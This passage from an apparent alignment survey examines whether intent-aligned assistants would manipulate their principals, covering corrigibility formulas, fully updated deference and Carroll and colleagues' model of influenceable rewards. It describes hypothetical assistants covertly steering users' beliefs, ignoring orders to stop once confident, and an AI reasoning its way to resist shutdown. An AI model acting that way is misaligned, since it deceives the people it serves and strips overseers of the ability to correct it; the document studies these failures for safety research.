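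Christiano's definition of intent alignment favours the third assistant, because it concerns what the principal wants the assistant *to do*, and Martin doesn't want it to manipulate him into converting. An assistant that tries to satisfy as many of his wants as possible has a slightly different aim, though both could easily pass for helpfulness in training. The second assistant is safer than the first, but its limit on manipulation may not come from what Martin wants. If he would gladly accept a little manipulation in an emergency, an assistant that still refuses is following a separate rule against manipulation, and the claim was that an intent-aligned assistant wouldn't need one.

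### A slightly wrong picture of what someone wants

The critic who told Herd in 2024 that an assistant might gain by moving the pointer also raised an objection that applies to the first assistant. Developers might teach an AI exactly how much people dislike manipulation but get some of their other wants slightly wrong. It would then be unclear how the AI would weigh that dislike against the other wants. If manipulation led to enough future value, it could still have positive expected value, meaning that its benefits outweigh its costs once each is multiplied by its probability.

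Martin's case shows how small an error can lead the assistant to manipulate him. Suppose it correctly subtracts 8 points for manipulation, and its only mistake is to overestimate by half how strongly he wants to live. It therefore counts 1.5 points for each percentage point instead of 1. The open suggestion now scores 96 and hidden steering scores 97 (105 minus 8), so the assistant steers him.

Herd answered that avoiding manipulation seemed as simple as telling the AI, "most importantly, don't manipulate me", and asking it to explain what it understood manipulation to be so that both sides could agree on a definition. He thought language models already understood manipulation and instruction-following well enough, and that an AI would have to be pretty far off target for this to fail. The critic completely disagreed about instruction-following. For example, if an AI gives priority to earlier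 instructions, telling it later to stop won't work. Herd admitted that he hadn't fully worked out which instructions should take precedence, but he expected the principals to think hard about this and to experiment while they could still change the system. He considered "adequate" a low bar because people can use an AI that follows instructions approximately to help build one that follows them better. They eventually agreed that instruction-following has a basin of attraction of this kind, but disagreed about how wide it is.

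Herd's instruction answers the objection about expected value. "Most importantly" means the assistant should not weigh manipulation against survival at all, which makes the first assistant something like the second. The protection then depends on the agreed definition, and on the assistant continuing to accept corrections to it. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that many partially learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals, and offers a way to turn nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes made through designated channels. That would help Martin if he noticed the problem and asked for a correction, but he is unlikely to ask if he is content with his new religion.

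Byrnes has a different worry about limits. He imagines an AI that wants some outcome and also respects social norms, and he suspects that the desire for the outcome would eventually win. The AI might never break a norm, but it might reach its outcome by a slower route that gradually changes the norms themselves, even if it never intends to change them. He isn't sure about this and says it may turn out fine. An assistant that isn't allowed to steer Martin into faith could still recommend a flat near a church, then the choir, then lunch with the pastor. Each suggestion looks harmless, but together they may change Martin's idea of what counts as pressure by the time the pastor mentions baptism.

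### When telling him would spoil the effect

Most of the difficulty disappears if the assistant can be open with Martin. If it tells him why it thinks a congregation would help him, and accepts his answer, it is giving advice. The advice may change his life, and he may come to believe, but few people would say the assistant had manipulated him. Being around other people helps him just as much if he knows why the assistant suggested it. A series of suggestions needs a little more care, even if each is made openly, because Martin could happily agree to the flat, the choir and the lunch without knowing where they were meant to lead. If the assistant has an aim for the whole series, it has to tell him that too.

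So the case is hard only where telling Martin about the plan would stop it from working, which can happen in two ways. He may refuse once he knows. An assistant that can predict this already knows what he wants it to do, and the only question is whether it will put his survival above his answer. Or he may be happy to become a believer, but the plan stops working once he knows about it, because it is hard to believe in God on the grounds that belief is good for your heart. Even then, the assistant may be able to help him openly. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe, but couldn't, to take holy water and have masses said until belief came. If nothing like that would work for Martin, he might approve of the hidden plan on condition that nobody told him when it began. The third assistant would then go ahead. Whether it had manipulated him depends on whether hidden influence counts as manipulation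 even when the person welcomes it.

Ethicists discuss such cases as paternalism, which means interfering with someone for his own good without his consent. Philosophers in Kant's tradition object that a manipulator handles a person's mind like a machine instead of giving the person reasons, and that a good result doesn't make up for this. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can accept manipulation that does enough good, though many of them add that outsiders are often wrong about what is good for someone. Others hold that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed, as when a passer-by lies to a man on a ledge to get him down. On that last view, the assistant might be right to steer Martin into faith if his life depended on it. His case would still be a counterexample to the claim, which makes no exception for justified manipulation.

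## An assistant whose principal wants to change but distrusts the means

Martin had no wish to become religious, so an assistant that steered him into faith was changing him for the sake of something else he wanted. But people sometimes do want to change, and may still object to how an assistant would change them. In 2024 Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described such a case to Herd, with himself as the principal. On Monday, Harms wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he is wary of having his mind modified and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons.

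Harms thought an assistant that does what Max wants might well manipulate him into wanting to exercise, because underneath his caution he wants that change. A corrigible assistant would ignore Monday's preferences and follow Max's instructions, apart from taking steps that help him correct it. Max hasn't told it to change him, so it would leave him alone, and Harms added that it should do this even if Max's mistrust is unjustified.

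That addition makes the case harder than Martin's. Martin minded being steered because he thought the decision was his. Max may object because he thinks the procedure is risky, and he may be wrong. An assistant that knows the procedure is safe could reason that Max would agree if he knew this too, and that it serves him best by acting on his wish to change and disregarding his mistake.

Under Christiano's definition, the assistant should still refrain, because the definition concerns what Max wants the assistant *to do*, and he doesn't want it to touch his neurons. But the assistant could instead fill his evenings with films about runners and never mention why. Max has expressed no view about that, and it would get him the change he wants.

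### Should the assistant ask?

Herd thought he and Harms were saying the same thing. The assistant Herd had in mind does what its principal wants now, which probably includes not manipulating the principal's future values. In response to the exercise, Herd said that in Max's position he would both want and not want the manipulation. Since this is confusing for the person, Herd thought it should also confuse the assistant, which should ask when and how the person wants to be influenced. A good helper, he added, would also suggest that the person take time to work out the answer. Herd admitted that this could go wrong if the assistant guessed badly instead of asking.

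Harms answered that an AI may be clear about what a person wants even when the person is confused about it. An assistant that understands Max better than he understands himself may have no doubt left about what he wants, and so no reason to ask him or to stop when he tells it to. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The assistant's reason for asking disappears once it is sure enough that Max would endorse the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the change is worth 10 points to Max if he would endorse it on reflection and minus 20 if he wouldn't, and that the bother of being asked is worth minus 1. If the assistant is 70% sure he would endorse it, changing him without asking is worth 1 point on average (7 minus 6). Asking first, and going ahead only if he says yes, is worth 6 (7 minus 1). At 99%, acting without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is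 worth 8.9. Acting without asking becomes the better option above 95%, so the assistant stops asking at that point.

These calculations assume that Max's answer is reliable. If the assistant thinks his distrust is a mistake, it expects him to say no whether or not the change would be good for him. It then can't learn whether the change would be good for him from his "no" or from an order to stop.

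Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the general argument about using an AI's uncertainty to make it accept shutdown. The AI initially gives a probability of one third to each of three accounts of what it ought to value. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers walking towards the off switch, and concludes that the first must be wrong, which leaves it evenly split between the other two. If no single outcome does well on both, its best compromise may be poor. The AI may do better on both accounts if it shuts down and leaves the work to the programmers, because they know which account is right, even if they are less capable.

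But the AI could instead avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which account is right, and then pursue that one more effectively than they would. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is uncertain.

Arbital points out that the obvious repair, making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer by watching people, also removes its reason to defer. The AI defers because it thinks that what people do depends on the right answer, and if that's true, it can learn the answer by watching them.

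Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reduces the dispute to a joke about an AI built to satisfy human preferences. The AI announces that it will cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour, but it isn't quite sure which colour that is. It is uncertain, but about the wrong thing. Max's assistant could likewise be unsure whether he would prefer running or swimming, and ask him, yet have no doubt that it should make him want one of them.

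An assistant that had learned everything about Max would know that he wants it to stop when he says stop, and how much this matters to him. Arbital accepts the general point that designers would no longer need corrigibility if they could specify a starting point from which an AI would reliably learn people's true values. The danger comes from an assistant that has finished learning, has got something wrong, and treats objections as evidence it has already taken into account. Harms's argument therefore shows that checking protects Max only while the assistant is sufficiently unsure, and in the example the protection lapsed at 95% certainty. It doesn't show that an assistant with a correct understanding of Max would manipulate him.

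### Is a diary entry an instruction?

Herd had said that commands are particularly strong evidence of what someone wants. Harms asked how a command then differs from any other evidence. If he writes in his diary that he wants the AI to do something, should the AI act on the entry? The diary may be better evidence than an order, because people are often franker in private. He then supposed that the AI could read his innermost desires with tiny machines in his brain and arrange the world to match. The AI would be giving him what he wants, but Harms doubted that anyone should call it corrigible.

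Harms's own example of the difference is a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, pizza is worth 80 to her, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the others. If the servants always bring what she orders, her average meal is worth 70. If her orders came from randomly chosen tastes instead of her own, the average would be about 13. Harms measures her power over her diet as the gap between these averages, about 57.

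Now suppose the servants become so good at reading her body language that they bring pizza whatever she says. She eats better, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. Her power would also be zero if the servants, who found pizza easy to make, pressured her into always ordering it, since her orders would no longer depend on what she valued.

An assistant that correctly reads Max's wishes and therefore makes him love exercise is like the servants who ignore the order. Harms concluded that wants are the wrong thing to aim at. Like Herd's critic, he worried that an AI that serves wants might replace them with ones that are easier to satisfy. He thought that adding "without manipulating him" to the goal leads either to corrigibility or to something much more complicated.

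His alternative is to give an AI corrigibility as its only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. Such an AI obeys an order because obeying lets the principal correct what it is doing. If Harms is right, Max's assistant leaves him alone because it isn't trying to satisfy his wants, so its restraint is no evidence for the claim.

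### Doing what the principal means, and checking

Herd's own target is an assistant that follows instructions as the principal meant them and checks when in doubt. This assistant has less to learn, because it needs to know what people usually mean by their words but not everything they want. When it is asked to prepare a report for the first time, it repeats back which report it will prepare, where it will get the information and when it will finish. When it is asked to increase sales of one product, it doesn't choose a plan that takes customers from another product, because the boss might not want that.

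This rules out acting on the diary, since Max didn't address it to the assistant. In a similar test that Harms devised, Alice has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. One day, when she is sad, she sends her assistant out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. An assistant that serves her wants buys ice cream, but a corrigible one doesn't. Harms agreed with a commenter who guessed that an assistant following Herd's rule wouldn't either. Herd's assistant waits until Max tells it to help him exercise, and then asks what sort of help he wants.

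An assistant that tries to do what its principal means still has to work out what he wants. A commenter on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* argued that following instructions perfectly may amount to sharing the principal's values, since those values determine what he would have meant. The commenter imagined an assistant with a lot of initiative that responds to "fetch me coffee" by reorganising its principal's life until he sleeps better and no longer wants coffee. Another commenter gave the example of someone who keeps trying to quit smoking and failing. His behaviour has two interpretations, and no assistant can satisfy both. One is that he doesn't really want to smoke, and each cigarette is a mistake. The other is that he does want to smoke, and his attempts to quit are either a mistake or made for social reasons.

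Herd agreed that following instructions perfectly would require a perfect understanding of someone's values. But he thought instruction-following still tolerates faults much better than giving an AI the values directly, because the principal can clarify what he means and the assistant can ask as often as it needs to. The smoker could tell the assistant to hide his cigarettes but hand them over if he asks twice. His wants would still conflict, but he would have decided how the assistant should handle the conflict.

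Harms considered the target underspecified and worried that training for it could produce assistants that subtly manipulate their principals in the process of obeying them. Herd replied that an assistant sufficiently averse to serious mistakes would have much of the missing caution, and that corrigibility might be underspecified in the same way.

In 2025 Herd himself named four problems with the target, including an assistant that protects its last instruction from being changed, as in the coffee example. He proposed making it the assistant's main goal to accept future commands, and wrote that this fix "might also include careful instructions" against coercing the principal into giving commands. Those instructions would be a separate rule against manipulation, which an intent-aligned assistant wouldn't need if the claim is right.

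Another problem was deciding who the principal is. Herd had in mind impostors, groups that disagree, principals who die, and users who get round a model's training with cleverly worded requests. The problem arises for Max without any of these. Suppose that on Monday he does consent to the change and orders the assistant to ignore any objection he makes on Tuesday. If he then objects on Tuesday, an assistant that puts new commands first will stop. This keeps the assistant correctable, but Max can't use it to bind himself.

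Herd also warned that people will give foolish or malicious instructions, and that this becomes more dangerous as more of them control powerful AIs. Finally, developers train models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems all at once, and he thought this combination could have unpredictable effects in an assistant with a memory. If the assistant works out how to interpret its goals and remembers the conclusion, its goals have in effect changed. Max's assistant might decide that "help Max" covers his long-term wishes, and from then on it would act on them without waiting for instructions.

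### Comparing the principal with what he would have been

Harms tried to write corrigibility down as a formula. He began with empowerment, the amount by which an AI's policy (its whole way of behaving) increases the principal's power. An AI that maximised empowerment alone would have no objection to brainwashing, and would reshape its principal's values whenever that increased his power. So he multiplied empowerment by a second factor:

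corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Here π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. P(V | π) gives the probability of each set of values the principal might have under the AI's policy, and P(V | π₀) does the same for inaction. The function *sim* is 1 if these probabilities are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. The AI's score therefore drops with any change it makes to its principal's values. Harms multiplied the factors because he didn't know how much empowerment a given change in values should be worth.

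The formula doesn't distinguish counsel from manipulation, and Harms presented it as a stopgap for that reason. Suppose Max asks for lessons in the history of philosophy. Without them, the assistant's empowerment score is 10 and the similarity is 1, for an overall score of 10. The lessons would raise empowerment to 12 but change some of Max's values, lowering the similarity to 0.8. The overall score would fall to 9.6, so the assistant declines to teach him. Harms noted that the assistant might even brainwash its principal to undo changes that its own earlier actions had caused. The formula also conflicts with Harms's informal view that a corrigible assistant may help Max change his values if Max orders it to.

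In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argued that Harms had understated how bad the problem was, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. After Harms replied, Byrnes added that he might have overstated this. Much depends on whether "wants" means plans or values. If Max learns that his gym has closed, his plans for the evening change, but his values may not. Learning what exercise would do for his heart could change both.

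Harms accepted a different objection from a critic. If a cult would recruit Max while the assistant did nothing, protecting him from the cult makes his values differ from what they would have been, so the formula penalises that protection even if Max asks for it. Harms added that the assistant couldn't even let Max use a fortress to protect himself, and that in an extreme case it might manipulate him on behalf of the people who would otherwise have influenced him. Inaction is also a strange baseline over a long period. The owner of an AI that did nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If that one would have changed the owner's values, the real AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

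Byrnes considers replacing inaction as the baseline with what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. Moving someone towards those conclusions would be counsel, and moving them away would be manipulation. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI to want this. The test also wouldn't protect Max from the means he objects to, because it depends only on where he ends up. If he would want to exercise after such reflection, secretly rewiring him to want it would count as counsel.

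### One minute at a time

Harms's repair was to shorten the comparison to a single step. Harms imagines that each minute the AI has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing for that minute, and would compare the principal's values with what they would be if the AI had just frozen. Values change little in a minute, so these are roughly the values he has now. The assistant can then build him a fortress when he asks for one, even though living in it for years will leave him with different values than he would have had outside.

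The repair still allows harmful changes if they are slow enough. If an assistant moved Max's liking for exercise by a thousandth of a point each minute on a scale from 0 to 10, it could take him from one end to the other in a week without a noticeable change in any one minute. An AI that cares only about the present has no reason to plan such a campaign, which is part of what Harms hoped to gain. But it also has little reason to prevent a drift it causes by accident. Harms suggested adding a milder penalty for manipulating the principal's past and future selves, but did not work out the details.

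Another participant proposed that the assistant use no more influence than an instruction ordinarily involves. "Teach me about philosophy" allows for the student changing his mind, so the assistant shouldn't try to prevent that, but it shouldn't push him with subtly chosen framings either. It would compare the simple ways of carrying out the instruction and avoid those with unusually large effects on his values.

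Harms found this promising and asked about a propagandist who pays AIs to brainwash their principals. An assistant might spend its budget on a deal with him and use the proceeds for the lessons. The participant answered that the *kind* of influence should also be unsurprising for the task, and that the assistant might report such an offer to its principal instead of rejecting it, since a smoker, for example, could be glad to hear that his insurer will pay him to quit.

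For Max, a request for help with exercise would cover reminders and encouragement but not surgery, and probably not months of films with a hidden purpose. This standard is closer to what he cares about than the comparison with inaction, because it takes the means into account. But it relies on a shared sense of what is ordinary, which could shift if people got used to very persuasive assistants.

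In 2025 Harms reported a much worse flaw, in the part of the formula that measures power. The measure rewards an AI for carrying out orders well when they don't match the values it can see in the person, then subtracts how good the results are when they do match. Harms meant the subtraction only to set a sensible zero, but an AI can raise its score by obeying when orders and values don't match and, when they do, making the world as bad as possible by the standards of most possible values. Because people's orders usually match their values, in practice the AI would ruin the world.

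He had found the error while working through a toy problem, and none of the other researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed it. Removing the subtraction would leave an AI that might gather power for itself whenever its orders were unclear. He kept the formula only as a cautionary tale, though he still thought corrigibility was the right target. The comparison with inaction fails because it treats teaching and brainwashing alike, as he had said from the start, not because of this error.

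Harms wanted developers to train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, and had never wanted them to train it on the formula. When the critic asked how to collect such examples if nobody knows what manipulation is, Harms proposed starting with a small set of familiar tasks, trying to identify every form manipulation could take in them, and training the AI to be passive everywhere else. Max's wish to become someone who wants to exercise would probably fall outside those tasks. The assistant would then leave him as he is, whatever he wanted, because its developers had trained it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

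## Bob and the conspiracy content: a formal model of preferences the assistant can change

Harms's formula penalised every change in the principal's values, including changes the principal had asked for. Anyone writing a different formula has to decide which of a person's successive preferences the assistant should serve when the assistant's own actions influence those preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for comparing the possible answers.

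They start with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Like Max's Monday order, her first request was an attempt to bind her later self, and it isn't clear which Alice the assistant should obey. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that easing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

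### The model

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The AI acts one step at a time, a fixed reward function scores each step, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their model has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything in the person that affects how they rate the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
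- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′, if the AI takes action a when they are in s and θ.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action a and the world moves from s to s′.

A person in one cognitive state can also rate steps that happen while he is in another. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

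A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ is used to score every step, whatever state the person is in at the time. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person might come to have. The AI then can't simply do what is best for the person, because the person's possible selves disagree about what that is.

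The model assumes that the AI knows all these reward functions and how its actions change them. Real assistants know much less, but the assumption is useful here because it rules out misjudgment of how someone would react as the cause of anything objectionable the AI does.

### Bob's two sets of preferences

An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. He rates each step as follows:

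| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob doesn't want the content even if he has become a conspiracy theorist by the time he sees it, while influenced Bob wants it even if he has lost interest by then. Over ten steps, an AI that always does nothing scores 100 by natural Bob's reward function and −1,000 by influenced Bob's. An AI that always influences him scores −1,000 by natural Bob's and 1,000 by influenced Bob's. No policy is best by both reward functions, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

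An obvious way to settle it is to let Bob rate each step as he feels at the time and add up the ratings. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. If Bob starts in his natural state, the first step of influence costs 100 and every later one earns 100:

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 (−100 + 100) |
| 3 | 30 | 100 (−100 + 200) |
| 10 | 100 | 800 (−100 + 900) |

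An AI that maximises this total will leave Bob alone if it plans one or two steps ahead and turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans any further. (Two tables in the paper's appendix have influence giving the higher total sooner, but these rewards agree with the main text.) A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay the point at which influence gives the higher total. If the first step took 10,000 off the total instead of 100, that point would come at the 113th step, because each later step earns 90 more than doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible reward functions who can't change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, the best plan over a long enough period will always include it.

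These numbers would justify making Bob a conspiracy theorist for his own good only if we can add up a person's satisfaction over time and compare the ratings of his different selves on one scale. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. In another example in the appendix, a person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before the AI influences him, and rates them 25 and 20 afterwards. Both selves prefer inaction, so his preference is unambiguous. But over ten steps inaction totals only 50, while influencing him nine times and then stopping totals 185. An AI that maximizes the total would therefore influence him against the preference of both selves, because his later self gives higher ratings.

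Another reply is that natural Bob should object more strongly as the number of steps grows, since he would be losing more of his life to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may raise his numbers to get the result he wants, influenced Bob may do the same in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

### Counting only his first preferences

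The AI could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. It would then seem to have no reason to change them, and it does leave him alone if he starts in his natural state.

If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, though, the AI shows him conspiracy content at every step. If he loses interest, the AI influences him back, because it is still maximising his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again from time to time may not help, because if the AI has kept him in the influenced state, he will say he wants to stay there. Carroll and colleagues expect a therapy chatbot to make the same mistake if its developers base its goal on a user's initial preferences and the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might encourage those patterns even if the user was bound to question them later.

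Lock-in can also happen with less dramatic content than conspiracy theories. The 2026 paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models a society whose norms are changing, where personal assistants represent the values their users have held in the past. These assistants may slow their users' adaptation to the new norms without anyone intending it. Whether that is bad depends on the norms, since a user may be right to resist some of them.

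Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can also lead it to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his assistant could motivate him to, and he would then find that he hates being a poet. An assistant that serves only his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him at it, although he now rates every step as a poet at −10.

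### Eight notions of alignment

The paper compares eight rules for choosing whose ratings count. The table gives the results for Bob, starting in his natural state, and for Derek.

| Notion | Ratings that count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each step | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end, applied to every step | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry |
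| Initial reward | Those he has at the start, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | His own at each step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | His present ones, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
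| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, with inaction as the minimum standard | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward has some appeal because people often judge better in hindsight. But it gives an AI even more reason to influence Bob than real-time reward does, since his original objection no longer counts. Even over a single step, the AI can choose between a natural Bob, who gives 10 in hindsight, and an influenced Bob, who gives 100.

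Natural shifts reward accounts for how people would change without the AI. This avoids locking someone into his initial preferences, but Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet without the AI, so the AI still makes him one. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right cognitive state, but the model doesn't identify which state is right.

Only two of the rules leave both men alone. The constrained rule does so by forbidding any policy that changes how a person's reward function develops, which would also forbid most teaching. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is less strict. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person might have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

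EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total score when R_θ is used to score every step. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another.

ParetoUD permits influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. ParetoUD forbids the AI from influencing Bob, because natural Bob objects. In many situations, at least one possible self will object whatever the AI does.

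One of the paper's examples shows that this caution doesn't rule out manipulation. A man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. By making him more anxious about dehydration, the AI can get him to aim for three and so drink two. Each of his possible selves rates this above inaction, and ParetoUD recommends it. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. Many people would call it manipulation, since the AI uses his fear to get him to drink more. ParetoUD compares totals, so his wish to drink more water can outweigh his dislike of being frightened.

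Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD from the opposite direction. They think it would often recommend doing nothing. They also think AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so designers should govern this influence instead of trying to avoid it. Their proposed AI would try to increase a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. One limit is on conflict between layers of preference, such as momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values. Roughly, the total conflict over time may not exceed a set tolerance. Another limit is that the person, looking back at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

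Bob the conspiracy theorist easily passes the second test, because he looks back with delight. He may also pass the first if his new beliefs suit the rest of his life. Ruling out his case would then depend on the further limits that Kanwal and Tran want on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. Applying those limits requires deciding what they forbid and how much change is too much, which is the question the model was supposed to help answer.

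### Serving what Bob wants now

None of the eight rules, as the table applies them, quite describes the assistant that Christiano and Herd had in mind, which serves the principal's current wants and follows them when they change. Initial reward comes close but keeps serving old wants. The appendix describes a variant that fits better, in which the AI makes a new plan at every step. At time t it chooses the action that begins the best plan for the next H steps, scored entirely by the reward function the person has at time t:

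maximise the expected value of R_θt(step t) + R_θt(step t+1) + … + R_θt(step t+H−1)

This assistant doesn't influence natural Bob, however far ahead it plans, because the later rewards for doing so all come from the ratings of a changed Bob, which it doesn't count. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it shows him the content he asks for. If he then loses interest, it stops, whereas an AI serving his initial preferences would have influenced him to become a conspiracy theorist again. The result supports Herd's argument that an assistant which keeps following its principal's wants gains nothing, by its own standards, from changing them.

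It also means that the real-time maximiser, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, isn't a counterexample to the claim. Natural Bob doesn't want the AI to do this, so the AI isn't trying to do what he wants. But its objective is easy to mistake for intent alignment, because the AI does maximise Bob's satisfaction and Bob is satisfied. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective, with clicks as a proxy for satisfaction.

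Natural Bob wants the replanning assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he someday asks for them. But if a friend converts him, the assistant will supply them. It will also obey Alice when she orders fast food. Obeying may be the right way to treat an adult who has changed her mind, but it doesn't protect people from changes that someone else has manipulated them into.

Derek's case is harder to judge. The replanning assistant pushes him into poetry because he wants it now, and lets him stop once he hates it. Whether this is manipulation depends on how the assistant pushed him. It might have reminded him of his ambition or faked letters from admiring editors. The model represents both as a single action called "influence", with a single number for what Derek thinks of it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any change in how a person's reward function develops compared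 with inaction, which covers counsel as well as manipulation. They acknowledge that a person in the model can't directly express a preference about how his preferences change. His wish not to be manipulated can only appear as a lower reward for certain actions, like the penalty in Martin's example, so the model supports premise 4 no better than Herd's "probably" did.

### Does a short horizon help?

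An AI that plans only a step or two ahead won't influence Bob even under real-time reward, so some researchers have proposed keeping AI systems short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues find that a short-sighted AI can't learn to influence people in ways that take longer than its planning horizon, such as slowly getting someone addicted. It also has less time to make up for the initial loss from influencing someone, as with Bob. But it doesn't account for harms that arrive later. Clickbait gets a click right away but lowers the reader's trust in the site over time, so an AI that plans one step ahead chooses it, while one that plans further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, though a longer horizon might also make addiction worth pursuing.

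It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its developers keep retraining it on what users did next. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will behave as though it had planned the whole session.

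The assistant that replans by Bob's current wants leaves natural Bob alone however long its planning horizon is, because of whose ratings it counts. A short horizon would only make it worse at long tasks that he does want done.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge gets her moving, and once she is energised she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. She then wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

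Diana's rewards are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Yet many people who think the AI shouldn't influence Bob would think it fine to nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a right answer in each case, the mathematical model may not contain enough information to find it. If it is right to leave Bob alone and right to nudge Diana, any rule based only on the rewards, the actions and their effects must get one of them wrong, because those are the same in both cases.

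We judge the two cases differently because of facts that are in the story but not in the numbers. Exercise is good for Diana, and the nudge doesn't require her to believe anything false. Bob's new preferences rest on false beliefs that the AI gave him. Carroll and colleagues accept that a more complete model would include these facts, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant and put it into the rewards, especially for an assistant that deals with every part of a person's life.

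The same question arises even when no AI has influenced anyone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that people's moral preferences are unstable over time and argues that an AI should take account of "legitimate" changes but may ignore others. The AI should follow someone's later decisions if they reflect a properly formed view, but perhaps not if the person failed to consider all the information in front of them. To apply this, an assistant has to know why a person's preferences changed, which a record of those preferences won't show.

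An assistant that serves current wants leaves both Bob and Diana alone. That seems right for Bob, but Diana stays on the couch. The next time she is energised, she could ask the trainer to nudge her when she is tired. She would then be in Alice's position. If the trainer nudged her and she told it to go away, it would have to decide whether to follow her earlier request or her current one.

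## An assistant that shares its principal's goals and still withholds information

An assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another formal model of a person and an AI. Bob's AI could change what he wanted, but in this model the person's wants stay fixed. The person and the assistant have the same reward function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to work it out from what she does.

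*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant isn't told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wants. If it builds the walls too tall and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and breaks the other excess blocks. With a simulated player, the assistant cut the number of blocks the player had to place or break from about 200 to 158.

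Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove incentives for deception. The assistant gains nothing by fooling the person into giving it a good rating, because its score depends on whether she gets what she really wants. Premise 1 of the claim, that the assistant is trying to do what its principal wants, is therefore close to true by construction.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an assistant would ever withhold information from its principal. In their version of the game, each player sees only part of the world.

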